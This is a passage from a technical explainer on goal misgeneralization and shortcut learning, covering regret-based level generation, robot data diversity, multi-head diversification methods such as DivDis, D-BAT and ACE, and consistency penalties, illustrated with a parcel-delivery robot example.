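The guarantee weakens if the policy can't observe everything relevant. Suppose the parcel robot must sometimes guess which of two identical doors to take. Every policy has some regret at those doors, and the adversary can keep choosing them. Reducing the regret on wet floors below that amount then doesn't improve the training objective.

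Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler adversary, which looks for levels where the policy's return is low, in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. In most runs, about 80% of the levels it collected were unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and the mice did not learn to cope with even ordinary mazes. An adversary that looks for high regret would not favor unsolvable mazes, because the best possible return in them is 0 and the regret is therefore 0 too.

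### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in 13-by-13-square mazes. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with additional runs at 0 and 1, and tested every policy on distinguishing levels.

| Maze | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
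| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same square | Cheese and dish in separate places | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the mouse gets a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful. Policies trained on too few distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary levels and competently pursued the proxy goal on the distinguishing ones, so they had not simply failed to learn.

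The researchers tested two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes altered copies of the stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. Once it finds one useful level, it can fill the store with similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked at a share of 1%, and some worked at lower shares. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact regret of each level, it did well in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

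At α = 0, the result depended on what the edits could change. In the main experiments, they could not separate the cheese from the corner or the dish, so ACCEL never generated a distinguishing level and failed. It succeeded when edits could move the cheese freely. Constant inputs have α = 0 by definition, so an adversary can help only if it can change them. For example, it cannot create a wet floor if the robot's simulator has no setting for water.

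Regret-based training took about twice as long as domain randomization in the two cheese mazes (80 minutes versus 40). When the researchers tested policies trained this way in one maze, placing the cheese in each of 122 squares in turn, some that did well on average still failed for particular squares.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

Nobody knows the best possible return in a realistic task, so the adversary has to estimate it. A common estimate is the highest return achieved in that level during training. The estimated regret is this maximum minus the policy's current average return.

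In Keys and Chests, the estimate was badly wrong. Distinguishing levels have only three chests, so a mouse rarely gets a high return there by luck. The highest recorded return therefore stayed low, as did the estimated regret, and the adversary passed over the levels most needed for training. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than plain domain randomization, apparently partly because it made copies of the wrong levels. ACCEL succeeded with exact regret, which the researchers calculated by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests.

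The parcel robot could have the same problem. If it has failed every wet delivery so far, its best return and its average return on wet floors are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, as if wet deliveries were impossible. Engineers can get a better estimate by training a separate copy only on wet deliveries and using that copy's return as the standard. If they already know which input was constant, they may not need an adversary, because they can set the share of wet deliveries themselves. Regret-based training is more useful for finding combinations that nobody thought of.

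### Why no single percentage is enough

The shares of 1%, 2% and 10% come from particular games and training runs, and two further experiments show how much they can vary. In Cheese on a Dish, the policy received the dish's position in six input channels and the cheese's position in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used one channel for each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Additional channels made domain randomization much more vulnerable, while the regret-based methods performed about as well as before. A cue that reaches the policy through many sensors or pixels probably needs more counterexamples than a cue given as a single number.

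Longer training lowers ε, so by the argument above it should also lower the share that training needs. In practice, it lowered the share only slightly. With a share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually recovered when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The range of values matters as well as their frequency. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the CoinRun coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level also found it elsewhere. A limited range worked less well in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a region around one corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues confined the moved cheese to a region near the corner, domain randomization failed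 for every region size they tried, though regret-based methods sometimes succeeded.

Engineers also can't safely guess which cue a policy will follow and vary only that one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but shape generally influenced their agents' choices more than colour did.

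Brown and Young also provide evidence about timing. They trained 96 agents to find one object and then trained the same agents to find another. Afterwards, the agents still favoured features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second object's other features. This evidence is indirect because the experiments changed the goal rather than adding variation to an input. Still, it suggests that it is better to vary an input from the start than to add a short corrective phase to a finished policy.

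### What robot data add

Robot arms mostly learn from human demonstrations, which are slow to collect, so it matters what kind of variety the demonstrations contain. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reviews the evidence on this question. In one of the largest experiments, Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. They found that the number of different environments and objects in training predicted success in new ones far better than the number of demonstrations did. Similarly, extra runs in building 1 would help the parcel robot much less than a few runs in each of several other buildings.

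Filming each demonstration with several cameras at once varies the viewpoint without requiring extra demonstrations. *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) uses this method and reports large savings in human effort. The method also ensures that every task appears from every viewpoint, which is essential.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) examines Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many laboratories. Each laboratory had its own rooms, cameras and tasks, so the surroundings nearly reveal the task. Three policies trained on the collection consistently picked up a coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel. The two tasks come from different parts of the collection.

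The researchers measure how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the viewpoint, predicts a relevant one, such as the task. For two equally large datasets with no viewpoints or tasks in common, their measure is

4/(C + 4),

where C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two datasets, in bits. With one viewpoint and one task in each, C is 0 and the measure is 1, a complete correlation. With eight equally common viewpoints and eight equally common tasks in each, every factor contributes 3 bits, C is 12 and the measure falls to 0.25.

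But more variety within each dataset doesn't restore overlap, because a viewpoint from the first still never occurs with a task from the second. In simulation, the added variety helped three different policies with the missing combinations, so it evidently influenced which rule they learned among those that fit the data. Only data that the two datasets share can determine the response to those combinations.

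Xing and colleagues tested this with a real arm. They fine-tuned the policy π0 on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. They rated how strongly the policy relied on the viewpoint, from 0 upwards:

| Training data | Reliance on viewpoint | Success with swapped viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
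| Plus artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Filming the third object from the other side helped the policy with the first two, even though nobody had filmed those from that side. The policy applied what it had learned from one case to others, as happened with the everyday sentences that helped fine-tuned language models.

Adding variety can also do harm. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoints, and success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. The viewpoint had become a better clue to the task, even though the data would have looked better if judged by the number of viewpoints alone.

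If the training data contain a few counterexamples, giving them more weight may be enough. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulled books from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. Each movement occurred more often with one background colour. A method called Cupid traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time. Rebalancing cannot help with an input that never varied, because there are no counterexamples to give more weight to.

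Artificial images are an easy way to add variation, but more of them is not always better. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a video generator to change backgrounds and lighting in real demonstrations. Robustness did not rise steadily with the share of artificial data, and too much of it could make training unstable. Choosing the mixture with their method improved success in unfamiliar conditions by over 54%.

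It also helps to distinguish variety in the surroundings from variety in the movements a robot has to copy. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) reports that more varied movement paths help up to a point and then hurt, possibly because the policy sees conflicting actions for similar situations. However, *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (Sirigiri, de Lara and Agia, 2026) found that policies trained on demonstrations chosen for diversity did better than policies trained on a random selection. The two results are compatible if most datasets have less variety than is ideal.

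### Planning the variation for the parcel robot

For each constant on the audit's list, the engineers can write down the values the robot may meet in use and sample from the whole range during training, with some margin. For the wet-floor sensor, this includes damp patches that read 0.4 as well as puddles that read 1. For the site code, it includes numbers that no building has yet.

To choose how often to include wet floors, the engineers need a tolerable loss and an estimate of ε. Suppose they can accept an average loss of 0.1 on wet floors and believe that training ends within 0.01 of the best return. The ε/α rule then requires wet floors in at least 10% of training deliveries, even if only one real delivery in a thousand is wet. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared their maze results with those of policies trained only on distinguishing levels, and the engineers can check their estimate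 in the same way. If a copy trained only on wet deliveries averages 0.8 on wet floors and the main policy averages 0.6, the main policy's regret there is at least 0.2. That is more than the engineers can accept, so the policy needs more wet deliveries or longer training.

Training with a large share of wet deliveries need not make the robot worse on dry floors, because it can use its sensor to distinguish wet floors from dry ones. By the same rule, a share of 50% limits the loss to 0.02 on both kinds of floor. Without the sensor, the robot would have to use one speed for all floors, and that speed would be too slow if wet floors were more common in training than in reality.

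The engineers should draw each input independently of the others and of the task, but this alone can leave some combinations rare. If water and heavy loads each occur in 10% of deliveries, they coincide in only 1%, and with ε = 0.01 the rule gives no guarantee for heavy loads on wet floors. If each occurs in 50%, they coincide in 25%, which limits the loss there to 0.04. With many inputs, it is impossible to make every combination common, so the engineers should directly sample the combinations they expect at each new site.

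The variation has to continue until training ends, or the policy's own behavior may make an input constant again. After training, the engineers should repeat the audit and run the intervention tests on values they left out of training, since a good average can hide failures in particular cases, like those in the mazes.

### Randomizing an input that matters

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably distinguishes levels. If it doesn't, varying the input can do more harm than holding it constant.

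If the site code is only a label, changing it doesn't affect the reward. The engineers can therefore replace it with random numbers in the existing log and leave every action and reward as it was, without needing new buildings. The robot then learns that the right speed doesn't depend on the code, which forces the weight u to zero.

If they do the same with the wet-floor sensor, the robot learns to ignore water. On a dry floor, the right score at the average distance is 2 whether the altered reading is 0 or 1. Fitting the data then requires b = 2 and u + b = 2, so u must be 0 instead of the sensible −3. The original data did not determine u, but the altered data force it to this wrong value.

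This can still happen when the training data includes some real water. Suppose 1% of training deliveries encounter real water, and the engineers add false wet readings to another 10% to make the robot tolerate sensor faults. Only one in eleven wet readings then indicates real water, so the robot is right to pay little attention to them in training, but doing the same is dangerous in a building where the sensor is reliable.

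A robot can learn the same mistake in a simulator, where it is harder to notice. If the simulator draws puddles and switches the sensor on but leaves the friction unchanged, driving fast through water is not penalized. A reward for punctuality that leaves out collisions has the same effect, and so do demonstrations by people who drive through simulated puddles at normal speed. The engineers therefore have to change the floor itself, in simulation or in a real corridor, and check that a robot that ignores the water gets a lower return than one that slows down.

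The engineers may not know whether an input matters. If the site codes do go with polished floors, for example, overwriting them with random values would remove the only warning. In that case the engineers need data from other buildings before they randomize anything. Until they have it, leaving the input constant at least keeps the problem visible. After randomization, a count of distinct values no longer flags the input, policies trained from different seeds all show that it has no effect, and every check made so far suggests that the policy has learned the right response.

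## Using unlabelled data when two cues always agree in training

Varying an input during training helps only if the engineers have the right reward or label for each new case. Often they have only recordings from where the system will work, with no record of the right action. These recordings can still help if two inputs that always agreed in training sometimes differ in them. Most research on this concerns image classifiers.

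### Birds and their backgrounds

The best-known benchmark is Waterbirds, which consists of pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of landscapes. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so it can do well in training using only the background. Whether that is a mistake depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the task were to sort the images by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the misleading one.

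Of the 4,795 training images, 240 break the pattern, so the overlap is weak but not zero. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background, which is zero for a classifier that uses only the background.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) removed the exceptions to create Waterbirds-CC, where CC stands for complete correlation. The background is then constant within each class, so a classifier can ignore the bird and make no training errors. The paper did the same to CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the same construction for language models, keeping only positive restaurant reviews that mention the ambiance and negative ones that don't.

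### Why reweighting needs exceptions

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) and JTT (just train twice) are two common remedies for misleading cues. Group DRO requires a background label for every training image. It calculates the average loss for each combination of bird and background, and gives more weight to the combinations with the highest loss. JTT doesn't require background labels. It trains one classifier, then trains a second with the images the first got wrong repeated many times. If the first classifier relies on the background, most of its errors will be images that break the usual pairing of bird and background.

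In the original Waterbirds, counting each of the 240 exceptions (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water) about 19 times gives them as much total weight as all the other images. Waterbirds-CC has no exceptions. Group DRO therefore has only two combinations of bird and background left, and a classifier that uses only the background gets both completely right. JTT may still collect a few misclassified images, but none of them are exceptions.

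### Training two heads to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, or heads, each a complete classifier. All heads fit the labelled training data, while a penalty pushes them to disagree on unlabelled deployment data. Someone then labels a few deployment cases, and the head that gets the most right becomes the final classifier.

The training loss is

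Σ E(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ R(fᵢ),

where the first and last sums run over the heads and the middle one over pairs of heads. E is a head's ordinary loss on the labelled data. R keeps a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled case, by penalizing it if its answers occur in very different proportions from those the engineers expect. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data:

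I(f₁, f₂) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled cases in which the first head answers a and the second answers b. The mutual information is zero if one head's answer does not help predict the other's. With two possible answers, it is at most 1 bit.

Take the earlier example of a warning cone beside every puddle in the parcel robot's training. The labelled data tell the robot to slow down when it sees both and to drive at full speed when it sees neither. Four rules fit these data. If the first head has learned to slow down for cones, its mutual information with the second head depends on the second head's rule and on how often cones and puddles occur separately in the new recordings:

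| The second head slows down for | Separate in half the recordings | Separate in a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Cones | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cones or puddles | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Only a cone and a puddle together | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Puddles | 0 | 0.53 |

In the middle column, where all four combinations of cone and puddle are equally common, only the puddle rule brings the penalty to zero. A second head that always contradicted the first on the recordings would get a penalty of 1 bit, the same as a copy, because we could still predict each head's answers from the other's. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because a head and its exact opposite rely on the same features.

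The method works here because puddles predict slowing down in the training data as well as cones do. A wet-floor sensor that always read 0 predicts nothing in that data, so disagreement alone is as likely to produce a head that speeds up on wet floors as one that slows down. The method is therefore better suited to conditionally constant inputs than to inputs that never changed.

### Results with complete correlation

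Lee and colleagues compared DivDis, with two heads and 16 labelled deployment cases, with ordinary training, JTT and Group DRO. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Label and cue | Random guessing | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Bird, background | 50.0 | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA-CC-1 | Open mouth, lipstick | 50.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
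| CelebA-CC-2 | Attractive, smiling | 50.0 | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| MultiNLI-CC | Contradiction, negation words | 33.3 | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

The comparison is uneven, because the other methods had neither the unlabelled data nor the 16 labels. But labels alone don't explain the gap, since on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis with 4 labelled deployment cases did better than two methods that trained on 128 of them. Training two networks and keeping the better one reached only 36.0% on Waterbirds-CC, presumably because both networks had learned the background.

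Encouraging disagreement can also worsen results. In a third version of CelebA, where the label was wavy hair and the cue was high cheekbones, DivDis reached only 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training and 83.7% for Group DRO. Ordinary training already favoured the intended feature there, so engineers should include an ordinary classifier among the candidates.

Lee and colleagues also varied the strength of the correlation in MNIST-CIFAR, where each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. With complete correlation, zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks, and the classifier has to learn to identify the vehicle. Ordinary training, Group DRO and JTT did no better than guessing, while DivDis exceeded 75%. DivDis lost its advantage as the training data included more exceptions. On the original CelebA, which has exceptions, JTT reached 81.1% and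 DivDis 55.0% when the researchers tuned both with group labels. Without group labels for tuning, JTT dropped to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

With more than two cues, DivDis may fail to learn the hardest one. In another test, each image combined four pictures that all predicted the label perfectly. The best of four DivDis heads reached 99.4% accuracy on the handwritten digits but 53.4% on the vehicles, barely above chance and below the upper bound of 68.7%.

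### How often the cues must differ

The mix rate is the share of unlabelled cases in which the two cues disagree. In the table of cones and puddles, lowering it from a half to a tenth raised the penalty on the correct pair of heads from zero to 0.53 bits. The heads can then reduce their penalty by disagreeing about something else, even if they have learned the two correct rules.

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, is suited to a higher mix rate. It trains one classifier in the ordinary way, then trains a second to disagree with it on every unlabelled case. The penalty for each case is

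−log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the answers 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the probability that they answer differently if each draws its answer independently. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that if colour and shape always agree in training, never agree in the unlabelled data, and the first classifier has learned colour, then the second will learn shape.

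*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed both penalties in a two-cue example. D-BAT found the intended rule when the cues always disagreed in the unlabelled data, and a version of DivDis that trains its heads one after another found it when they disagreed half the time. On MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the share of unlabelled examples with disagreeing cues moved away from each method's ideal.

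A third method, ACE (algorithm for concept extrapolation), trains the heads to disagree on only some of the cases. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, in which the user sets a lower bound on the mix rate. Suppose the robot's engineers have 1,000 recordings and set the bound at 10%. ACE selects the 50 recordings in which the first head is most likely to choose "slow" and the second "fast", and the 50 in which the reverse is most likely. It trains the heads to give those answers more confidently and leaves the other 900 recordings alone. If at least 50 recordings contain cones without puddles and at least 50 contain puddles without cones, the correct pair of heads gets no penalty.

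Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six completely correlated datasets of images and text, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. They measured how well the two heads together captured both cues, using the true labels to match heads to cues. ACE with a bound of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10%, but got worse as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 50%, ACE beat the other methods at mix rates of 50% and above, but did poorly below that. DivDis did its best at a mix rate of 50%, and D-BAT did its best at 100%.

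So no single setting works everywhere, and the engineers need some idea of the mix rate before they have labels. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the bound until ACE's loss on held-out data rises sharply. This worked very well on artificial images and moderately well on realistic ones, but they used the true mix rates and test results to decide what counts as a sharp rise. The usual benchmarks also make DivDis look somewhat better than it is, because their mix rates are typically close to 50%, while a new building may have very few puddles without cones.

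The other settings are also hard to tune. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on labelled training data was a good guide to the best settings for DivDis on the original Waterbirds and CelebA datasets. But on completely correlated data, Daniels and colleagues found almost no relation between the loss on held-out training data and DivDis's accuracy in deployment.

### Disagreement about the wrong thing

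The heads can satisfy the penalty without learning the intended cue if the deployment data differ from the training data in some other obvious way. Suppose the new buildings have brighter lights. The second head could copy the cone rule in dim light and reverse it in bright light. It would fit all the labelled data and disagree with the first head on every new recording, as D-BAT requires, without using the puddles. Under DivDis, it could instead reverse the rule in a random half of the bright recordings, which would bring the mutual information to zero. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that badly chosen unlabelled data can create a new shortcut like this, and Daniels and colleagues say that ACE's heads may also disagree because of unrelated features.

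Adding heads doesn't rule this out. Suppose the robot should slow down in both of two unlabelled recordings. Three heads could predict "slow, fast", "fast, slow" and "fast, fast". Any two of them agree on at most one recording, yet none is correct on both. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n unlabelled cases there can be 2n − 1 heads that are just as diverse, none of which is correct on more than half the cases.

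In practice, the result depends heavily on the network's inductive bias. When Benoit and colleagues tried various architectures and kinds of pretraining on two datasets, the best choice beat the second best by 10 to 20 percentage points. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis with the second-best network reached a worst-group accuracy of only 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. When they trained D-BAT on the same labelled images with one unlabelled set, a simple network reached 89.2% and a convolutional network 56.7%. With a different unlabelled set, they reached 55.4% and 77.0% respectively.

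The unlabelled data need not come from the deployment setting itself, but it helps if they do. Pagliardini and colleagues trained D-BAT on pairs of digits and photographs with two kinds of unlabelled data. The "related" images below paired the same digits with other things, such as frogs and cats in place of cars and trucks. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Training images | Ordinary training | D-BAT, images from deployment | D-BAT, related images |
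|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digits with vehicles | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |

If no recordings with the missing combinations exist, it may be possible to generate some. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* reports that an image generator trained on correlated features can produce new combinations of them at certain stages of its training. The method uses these images as unlabelled data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't need a separate unlabelled set. But if the cues agree in all the available data, two heads can disagree on a case only if one of them gets it wrong, and such a disagreement doesn't separate the cues.

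### Choosing a head

Even if one head has learned cones and another puddles, the training data can't show which to keep. DivDis uses labels for the cases where the heads disagree most. On MNIST-CIFAR, one label was enough to find the better head, compared with 32 when cases were chosen at random. If cones and puddles occur separately in a tenth of the robot's recordings, the engineers would have to label 29 random recordings for a 95% chance of including one that could show which head is better.

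More labels may be necessary if both heads also make other mistakes. Lee and colleagues prove that the best of N heads wins with probability at least 1 − δ after

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ²

random labels, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the two best heads. For two heads with a gap of 10 percentage points, 877 labels guarantee the right choice with a probability of 95%.

A single classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to which cases need labels. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows that a classifier that has learned a misleading cue can be confident and wrong in exactly the cases that break the training pattern. For example, a robot that has learned to slow down for cones may be confident that it needn't slow down for a puddle without one.

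Information other than labels can also help decide between heads. Lee and colleagues coloured the image regions that influenced each head, and a person could see that one head used the digit and the other the vehicle. Since such maps can mislead, the robot's engineers should also edit a cone out of some images and see which head changes its answer. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) relies on what a language model learned before fine-tuning. It assumes that a misleading factor was unrelated to the task in the broad pretraining data, so the link between them in the fine-tuning data differs from what the model learned in pretraining.

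In some tasks, knowing how the cues can differ is enough to choose the correct head. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on detecting false measurements, for example when sensors indicate that a diamond is still in a vault but someone may have tampered with them. In the trusted training data, the sensors were always right. Tampering can only hide a loss, so whenever the heads disagree, the head that predicts "no diamond" is correct. ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialised method on this dataset. On a second dataset, it beat the simple baselines but not that method.

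### From classifiers to policies

For a policy that acts over time, the heads can represent different goals instead of different labels. Armstrong and colleagues applied an earlier version of ACE to CoinRun. They let the agent explore 50 levels without reward, with the coin moved away from the end, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. ACE used the recordings to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by comparing two images. The agent then trained with the chosen reward for another 100,000 steps in the new levels.

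| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Trained on the average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Trained on the reward a person chose | 71.7% |

The chosen reward changed the agent's behaviour as well as its score. In a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, the new agent turned back for the coin. But it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The results also cover only one game and come from the company that developed the algorithm, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between training seeds.

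Candidate reward functions are easier to compare than candidate policies because engineers can apply them all to the same recordings. Policies that choose different actions soon reach different states, and the recordings may contain only one policy's states. However, choosing a reward function means training the agent further in the new setting, where it may find states that the function scores highly by mistake, so engineers should check its behaviour over whole episodes.

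As in the audit, the recordings depend on the policy that collected them. The CoinRun agent explored mostly by moving right, which took it past some of the moved coins. If the parcel robot's old policy keeps away from puddles, its recordings may contain too few puddles to separate them from cones. The engineers could send a person with a camera through the new buildings instead.

The regret-based training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues needs a reliable reward in distinguishing levels. The CoinRun experiment instead uses unrewarded recordings and one human choice. Both methods need access to distinguishing levels. If every puddle in the new buildings also has a cone beside it, the two candidate rewards give every recording the same score, and the person has no basis for choosing between them.

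## Removing, penalising or restricting the response when no new data can be had

Sometimes engineers can't get the missing data. For example, the new building may still be under construction, or the simulator may have no setting for water. They can then remove the input that stayed constant during training, penalize the policy for responding to it, or limit what the policy does when the input takes a new value. The choice depends on what they know about the input from other sources.

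### Removing an input that doesn't matter

If the engineers are sure that the site code is only a label, they can delete its column and retrain the robot. They can also keep the trained policy and send it the training value, 1, in every building, inserting it before any normalizer. With the weights gradient descent produced earlier (u = b = 1), the robot then behaves everywhere as it does in building 1. Sending 0, a common way to blank out an input, would be wrong because the robot would behave everywhere as it does in building 0.

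Neither method is enough when other inputs carry the same information. Suppose the robot also receives a wall-colour signal, which is 1 for the white walls of building 1 and 0 for the grey walls of building 0. This signal was constant in training too, so gradient descent from zero splits the intercept of 2 equally between the code's weight, the wall colour's weight and the offset. In building 0, at 4 metres of clearance, the robot then behaves like this:

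| What the engineers do | Score | Probability of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Always send a code of 1 | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| Delete the code and retrain | 1 | 0.73 |
| Always send the training values of both inputs | 2 | 0.88 |

Deleting the code and retraining works less well than holding it at 1, because retraining moves the code's share of the intercept to the other two weights. The robot then depends more on the wall colour than before.

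The training log can't show which other inputs are proxies for the site code, because the code never varied in it. Retraining the audit's classifier without the code, on recordings from both buildings, can show whether the remaining inputs still identify the building, and an intervention test can show whether the policy uses that information. However, camera images nearly always identify the building, and the robot needs its camera.

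### Penalizing the response

A consistency penalty suits properties that nobody can delete, such as the colour of a wall in an image. During training, the policy receives each recorded state s and an altered copy f(s), and any difference between its two outputs adds to the loss:

training loss + β · average of KL(π(·|s), π(·|f(s))).

Here π(·|s) is the policy's action probabilities in state s, and β sets the penalty's strength. The KL divergence between probabilities p and q is Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)], which is zero if they are identical. The copy needs no recorded action, because the policy's output for the original state serves as the target. DrAC, a method that adds this penalty to PPO, also penalizes the squared difference [V(s) − V(f(s))]², where V is the critic's estimate.

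A gradient penalty uses no copies. It adds the squared slope of the policy's score with respect to the input z:

training loss + β · average of (∂score/∂z)².

Suppose the robot has only the site code and the offset, and the altered copies have a code of 0. With u = b = 1, the action probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 for the original and 0.73 and 0.27 for the copy, so the KL divergence is 0.067. With u = 0 and b = 2, the divergence is zero and the robot fits the training data just as well. The gradient penalty is βu², which is weight decay on u alone, and it also leads to u = 0 and b = 2.

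Any positive β, however small, therefore removes the policy's whole response to a constant input if training lasts long enough, because nothing in the data counteracts the penalty. If an input varied in training, the data can counteract a small β, and the policy keeps part of its response. Engineers who are 90% sure that the code is irrelevant can't express their remaining 10% doubt by choosing a small β, so they need a separate safeguard, such as a check for new values while the robot is working.

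The two penalties differ for policies that aren't linear. The gradient penalty applies only at the input values in the data. The earlier robot, which subtracted 6 · max(0, z − 0.5) from its score, has a slope of zero at z = 0, so it would incur no gradient penalty. A consistency penalty would detect the response if it used a copy with z = 1, but it covers only the alterations that someone thought to make. If the copies change the site code but leave the walls white, training leaves the same dependence on wall colour as deleting the code would. If they change both together, the robot keeps its probability of 0.88 in building 0.

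### What the penalty assumes

*Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the condition DrAC relies on, which is that the alteration f must not change the right action probabilities or the value of the state. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such penalties as assuming that similar samples should be close together in the network's internal representation. The training data can't confirm this for a constant input.

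The penalty works just as well if the engineers apply it to the wet-floor sensor. The sensible weight of −3 lowers the probability of full speed from 0.88 to 0.27 when the sensor fires, which gives a KL divergence of 0.83. The penalty on this correct response is about twelve times the penalty on the harmful response to the site code. Training removes both responses, so a later test that finds no response to water shows only that the penalty worked.

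### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Experiments with consistency penalties mostly concern backgrounds and colours, which the researchers know to be irrelevant. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on five simulated control tasks with the default background and tested them with moving videos as the background. The standard algorithm had an average return of 145. Most of the improvement came from training the value function to give consistent estimates for original and altered images, which raised the return to 733. Adding a KL penalty on the policy raised it to 819, and the full method, which also learns to predict the next state and reward, reached 853.

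Sun and colleagues also tested a simulated car trained in clear weather at noon. It drove an average distance of 643 without a collision in training conditions, 564 on a wet road at noon, 442 in hard rain at noon, and between 242 and 271 in three wet or rainy conditions at sunset. Their method averaged 352 over the five test conditions, and the next best method averaged 208. Some of these conditions had slippery roads, so the right action may have changed along with the image. The sharp drop at sunset suggests that the change in light reduced performance more than the water did.

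They also give a theoretical argument for the penalty, but their formula can't be right in general. It limits the lost return to 2εγα²/(1 − γ)², where α is the largest total variation distance between the policy's actions in training and in use, ε is the largest advantage, and γ is the weight on future rewards. When only the immediate reward counts, γ is 0 and so the bound is 0, even though choosing a different action can reduce the reward. The earlier bound for inputs that are only labels avoids this problem because it adds up the distances themselves.

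Penalties can matter even more for agents that plan ahead with a learned model of their surroundings, because a small error in reading an image grows with every predicted step. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on clean scenes and tested them on seven kinds of visual change. They penalized differences between how the network encoded an image and its altered copy, and between what it predicted would follow each. Without these penalties, the agents kept 76% of their return on two control tasks but only 33% on two robot-arm tasks. The full method worked with three quite different kinds of altered image, which is encouraging for engineers who can't foresee the exact change. Rotating the camera remained a problem because it moves everything in the image.

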